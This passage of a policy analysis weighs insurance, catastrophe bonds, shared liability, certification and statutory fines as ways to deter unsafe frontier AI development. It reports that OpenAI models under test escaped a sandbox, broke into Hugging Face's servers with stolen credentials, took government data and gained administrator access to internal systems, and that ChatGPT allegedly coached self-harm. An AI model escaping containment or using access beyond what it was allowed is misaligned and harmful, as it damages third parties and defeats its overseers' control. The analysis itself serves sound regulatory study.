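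Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so would benefit from these ideas. The underlying paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), states that the company did not fund it, and Trout finished the research before joining.

A fire inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers, but CSIS says that insurers can't see which AI models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or whether the customers' claimed safety controls exist. An insurer of a frontier developer would have the same difficulty as a regulator in checking what the developer does.

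Cyber insurance shows that insurers can fail to improve conduct they can't easily observe. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would spread good security by charging well-protected companies less. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that this largely failed. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which a company could answer honestly even if it had forgotten to turn on a protection for some older accounts. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security did not make cover cheaper. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers.

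Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could likewise test models themselves. Trout also argues that even a crude premium slows a reckless industry, because it rises as companies deploy more AI. That may be true, but such a premium does little to discourage cutting corners, since a developer that skips a test pays the same as an equally large one that runs it.

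Insurers can also profit from hiding evidence instead of preventing harm. Trout acknowledges that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The customer then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Insurers would gain less from this under strict liability, because victims would not need to prove negligence.

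In 2026 many insurers began to withdraw coverage for AI risks. CSIS cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Some specialist insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, but such specialist policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer.

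The exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, and CSIS worries mainly that they will slow its adoption. Their effect on safety is less clear. A company without insurance pays for its own mistakes, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. If insurers can't see how careful a company is, the company may take more care without insurance, at least against harms it can afford to pay for. But then victims can claim only against the company's assets, and no insurer has a reason to inspect the company.

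CSIS recommends bringing insurers back with a public database of AI incidents and licensed private verifiers whose assessments insurers could use. Insurance would then depend on monitoring instead of replacing it. Insurers with their own capital at risk, as AI Frontiers proposes, have a reason to examine risks closely, but only for losses up to the amount of that capital. An insurer with $20 billion can lose no more than that in a $5 trillion disaster, so it can be judgment-proof too.

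### Catastrophe bonds and shared liability

Investors as a group have far more money than any insurer. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the fund would pay for some of the damage and the investors would lose that money. A developer with a better score on an independent safety index would pay a lower return.

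According to the proposal, investors would probably demand 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350–500 million. That would cover at most 0.01% of a $5 trillion harm, though the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers. The incentive is also small. Even if a poor safety score raised a developer's rate from 10% to 14%, it would pay only $4 million more a year on $100 million of cover. Compiling the index would also again require a trustworthy inspection inside the company.

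Choosing which event releases the money is also difficult. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would be faster but might not match the actual harm. Using a threshold for total losses across the industry would avoid disputes over blame, but would make every developer share the cost of one developer's carelessness.

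Nuclear power offers a precedent for pooling such risks. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped American operators' liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry could obtain. A joint pool of insurers now covers some nuclear risks, and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, covers others. Trout notes that insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

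Trout credits the insurers with much of the industry's later improvement in safety. But government inspectors were watching the same plants under detailed rules, so the record doesn't show that insurance could have replaced them. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent disasters.

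A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make frontier developers share any liability beyond what one of them could pay. Suppose five developers are each worth $800 billion, and one considers the $1 billion precaution. The precaution still saves that developer only $0.8 billion, but now also saves its four rivals a combined $3.2 billion. The rivals therefore have good reason to insist on it, or even to help pay for it.

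AI developers that insured one another through a mutual would have to check whether each member had taken precautions, which means inspecting a competitor's secrets. Large American law firms have formed mutuals despite competing with one another, so AI developers might be able to as well. But members of a mutual share losses, so a reckless rival's disaster could bankrupt a careful developer.

A government could take on the remaining risk. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which the government promises to cover AI disasters and charges each developer according to the risk it poses. The government would need to measure that risk. Trout also concedes that when the risk is to human existence, governments too are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages.

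### Trading liability for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes reducing liability for developers that volunteer for yearly audits by a licensed private body. If a developer met that body's standards, victims could not sue it for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also remain liable for its own use of its models, for example if one escaped during testing and committed fraud.

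Ball's strongest argument is that there is no clear limit to how general intelligence can be misused. Courts ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, and a developer of human-level AI could foresee almost anything people do with their minds. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will be as fundamental as telephone service. Victims also tend to sue whichever company has the most money, even if another is more to blame. Jurors without technical expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. And only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches victims.

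One weakness of the comparison with a phone company is that AI developers can do more to prevent misuse. They already train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter the answers, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to keep improving both. In the earlier example, a $10 million test saves $20 million in expected damages. If those damages would come from misuse and the auditor can't tell whether the developer ran the test, a certified developer saves nothing by running it. The exception for gross negligence helps only if victims can prove that the developer skipped the test, even though the auditor couldn't tell.

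Ball's proposal includes a safeguard against lenient certifiers. If the government withdrew a certifier's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But a government might hesitate to expose several major companies to lawsuits over one certifier's failure. Ball wrote the proposal while a fellow at the campaign group Fathom, though the paper says the views are Ball's own.

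A milder version would protect developers only when the damage was below a threshold such as $500 million. This would keep the threat of large lawsuits but remove liability for harms that a big developer could easily pay for, which is where liability works best.

Ball's proposal lets certification replace part of liability law. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that society generally does better with both liability and regulation. Regulators lack full information and so set some standards wrongly, while liability is weaker when victims may not sue or the company can't pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) also considers administrative costs. For frontier AI, the developer's better knowledge of its own models favours liability, but the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of tracing it favour regulation.

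## Are present penalties large enough?

A developer can be held liable only after someone suffers harm and traces it to the company. But it can be fined for breaking a safety rule, such as by skipping a required test, even if no one is harmed. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have enacted such fines for developers of the most advanced models. The maximum fines in the table come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the enacted law; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

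| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | State attorney general, in court | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one | State attorney general, in court | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one | State attorney general, in court | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
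| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The state fines apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and train models with a very large amount of compute. These developers can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, misleading the public about risk, not reporting a serious incident, or breaking their own safety framework. Illinois can also fine them for not having the yearly audit done. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement listing the developer's owners and contacts, and the fine for operating without one is a further $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

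Two of these caps were once ten times higher. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the governor signed the weaker version in March 2026. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of compute to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

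The laws also affect the enforcers' incentives. New York and Illinois charge developers the cost of administering their laws, which makes it harder for a legislature to save money by cutting supervision. Illinois pays the fines it collects into an attorney general's fund. In the inspection game, a higher fine reduces violations if the enforcer benefits from it, so the same fine may deter more violations in Illinois than in a state that sends the money elsewhere.

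Two proposals would go further, but neither is law. New York legislators have introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The plan came after an OpenAI model in training got into the portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and other government health systems. Mint reports that the government has also accepted a recommendation on possible criminal liability for failing to prevent harm.

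### What the fines can deter

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue skips a required test and releases a model one week early. If the head start adds 1% to that week's $385 million in revenue, the developer gains about $3.8 million. California's $1 million fine would not deter this even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine, $600 million for this developer, would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 0.6%.

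Both inputs are guesses, but the first, the developer's revenue, doesn't affect the result under EU law once turnover exceeds €500 million. Above that level, 3% of turnover is more than €15 million, so the fine rises in proportion to revenue, as the gain does, and the required probability of detection stays at 0.6%. California's cap is the same for developers of every size. It can deter a developer with $1 billion in revenue from taking this head start if the probability of detection is at least 19%, but it can't deter one with more than $5.2 billion even if detection is certain.

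The guess of 1% matters much more. The next table applies the EU's maximum fine to the same $20 billion developer but uses the larger gains from the earlier examples. In those examples, the developer spent $5 billion a year on inference and expected a new model to bring in another $5 billion a year.

| What the developer does | Gain | Detection probability needed with a $600m fine | Fine needed if the detection probability is 10% |
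|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a week early, adding 1% to that week's revenue | $3.8m | 0.6% | $38m |
| Drops a 1% filter for a year | $50m | 8% | $500m |
| Skips one week of testing | up to $96m | 16% | $962m |
| Skips six weeks of testing | up to $577m | 96% | $5.8bn |
| Drops a 20% monitor for a year | $1bn | cannot deter | $10bn |

Whether the EU fine is ample or nearly useless therefore depends on how much a delay costs. The figures for skipped testing are still upper limits. But rivals are often only weeks apart, and a developer that expects to lose customers for good may estimate that its gain from skipping tests is closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate.

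A single fine under the state laws deters none of the five. One skipped test might count as several violations, for example if the developer also published a misleading safety report and failed to submit a required assessment, but three violations would still cost at most $3 million in California. The fines also add little to the business a developer already stands to lose. In the earlier $50 million filter example, the prospect of losing $200 million in business deterred the developer at a detection probability of 25%. Adding a $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 24.9%. SB 53's reporting duties and whistleblower protections probably deter a company of this size more than its fines do, because they can raise the chance that customers find out.

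Daily fines work better against long violations than short ones. If New York could charge $1 million for every day that the filter was off, a year without it would cost $365 million, and a 14% chance of detection would be enough to make compliance pay. If the skipped test counted as a violation only for the seven days of the head start, the fine would be $7 million and the required chance of detection would be 55%. The effect of RAISE Act 2.0 would therefore depend on when the state considered a violation over.

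### Why the maximum is a poor guide

Regulators rarely impose the largest fine they can. The state laws require the fine to reflect the severity of the violation, and the Commission can fine a developer only for acting intentionally or negligently. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Google's parent company has revenue of several hundred billion dollars a year, so the fine was well under 1% of turnover. If the Commission fined the $20 billion developer 0.25% of turnover instead of 3%, the fine would be $50 million. The probability of detection would then have to be about 8% to deter the one-week head start and 100% to deter dropping the filter.

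Other sanctions can cost a developer far more than the fine. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the developer in the example earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, which is another guess, a withdrawal would cost it $96 million in sales a week, exceeding the maximum fine in just over six weeks. But a withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, so developers may doubt that the Commission would order one over a skipped test that had harmed nobody.

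Disgorgement, in which a court makes a company give up the profits of its misconduct, is a weak deterrent on its own. A developer that loses its $3.8 million gain only if caught still profits on average unless detection is certain. But disgorgement makes a small fine more useful. Together with a $1 million fine, it would deter the head start at a detection probability of 79%, whereas the fine alone would not deter it even if detection were certain.

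An injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, can also be expensive. If a judge ordered a developer to keep a monitor running, the developer would lose the saving from turning it off for as long as the order lasted. An order that delayed its next release by a week could cost it up to $96 million. Losing a contract worth more than $3 million a year in profit would also cost a developer more than the largest single fine in New York or Illinois.

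### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent attempt to use such remedies is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over tests the company ran in July 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

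On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, although it had told the public that it watched the tests constantly. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

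The suit makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, according to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing does too little good to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online.

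California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It also seeks injunctions and disgorgement, which is the return of any money or property OpenAI acquired through unfair competition. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments.

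OpenAI complained that the state had singled it out. It also told the Associated Press that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

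Penalties under the consumer law could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted only the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reported to the state, two defendants would pay about $400,000 between them. If it counted a million customers who had relied on a misleading statement, each defendant would pay $2.5 billion. SB 53 allows 400 times as much per violation, but its penalty section provides only for a fine. The older consumer law also lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could cost the company more and would do more for safety.

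Other states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A personal judgment could deter an executive who expects shareholders to bear any fine, as Volkswagen's shareholders mostly did. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others.

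### Enforcement so far

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office first used these powers within the month, sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, specifically how developers secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how developers monitor them after release. The Commission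 did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

A company that responds to these requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined for that alone. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The requests are therefore an early step towards a penalty. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer under the act yet.

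The training-data summaries show that visibility achieves little without a credible penalty. Anyone outside a company can check whether it has published one. Yet in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab reported finding 39 summaries at the start of August and judged that 20 more models should have had one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which it found a summary. The lab graded most of the published summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Several were hard to find, and no developer had listed the specific websites it collected text from.

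Until that week, a developer risked no fine for publishing nothing, so the count is a baseline for judging the new powers rather than evidence that they have failed. A second count in 2027 would be more informative. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, expects the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". This is plausible because developers have no earlier cases to help them estimate how likely a penalty is.

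The Commission also has a political reason to hold back from punishing American developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The threat of retaliation reduces what the Commission gains by punishing an American developer. In the inspection game, that smaller gain leads to more violations even if the fine and the chance of detection per audit stay the same.

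There is less to report about SB 53. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither claim in the November suit is for SB 53's own penalties. From January 2027, the state must publish yearly summaries of the serious incidents and employee reports it has reviewed. These will show how much information reaches the authorities, but the state will remove anything that identifies a developer, so readers won't be able to tell whether the state treated a particular company leniently.

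### The case against higher penalties

Higher fixed fines could protect the largest developers from competition. Under RAISE Act 2.0, a 30-day repeat violation would cost the $20 billion developer 0.45% of its yearly revenue. A newer company that had spent $1 billion on its models but earned only $200 million a year would lose 45%. Investors might refuse to fund such a company. Customers would then have fewer places to go if an established developer cheated them, so that developer would lose less if it were caught. Fines set as a share of revenue largely avoid this problem, although the EU's €15 million alternative could still equal 30% of revenue for a company that earns €50 million.

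Larger fines also give developers more reason to hide what they do. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million fine and a 20% chance of being caught, so its expected penalty is $20 million. If the government triples the fine, the developer may respond by writing less down and telling fewer employees. If that cut the chance of detection to 5%, the expected penalty would fall to $15 million. A government can counter this by fining concealment separately, as the EU does with misleading answers, and by reducing fines for developers that report themselves. Neither remedy stops developers from promising less in their safety frameworks.

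Unclear rules are a stronger reason for caution. OpenAI published a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab counts Sol's summary as missing, but accepts that OpenAI may not need a separate one if Sol is built on Luna and doesn't differ significantly from it. If a developer reads a rule honestly but has a 10% chance of being found wrong, a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $60 million, and the developer might keep the model out of Europe to avoid that risk. SB 53 protects statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for a developer that misreads its own framework.

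Regulators can often deal with this by clarifying a rule before they punish anyone for breaking it. New York's law lets its new AI office issue detailed regulations, and the Commission can first order a developer to correct a problem and reserve large fines for those that refuse. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and none of these objections justifies limiting a large developer's penalty to that amount when it knowingly skips a test that its own framework clearly requires.
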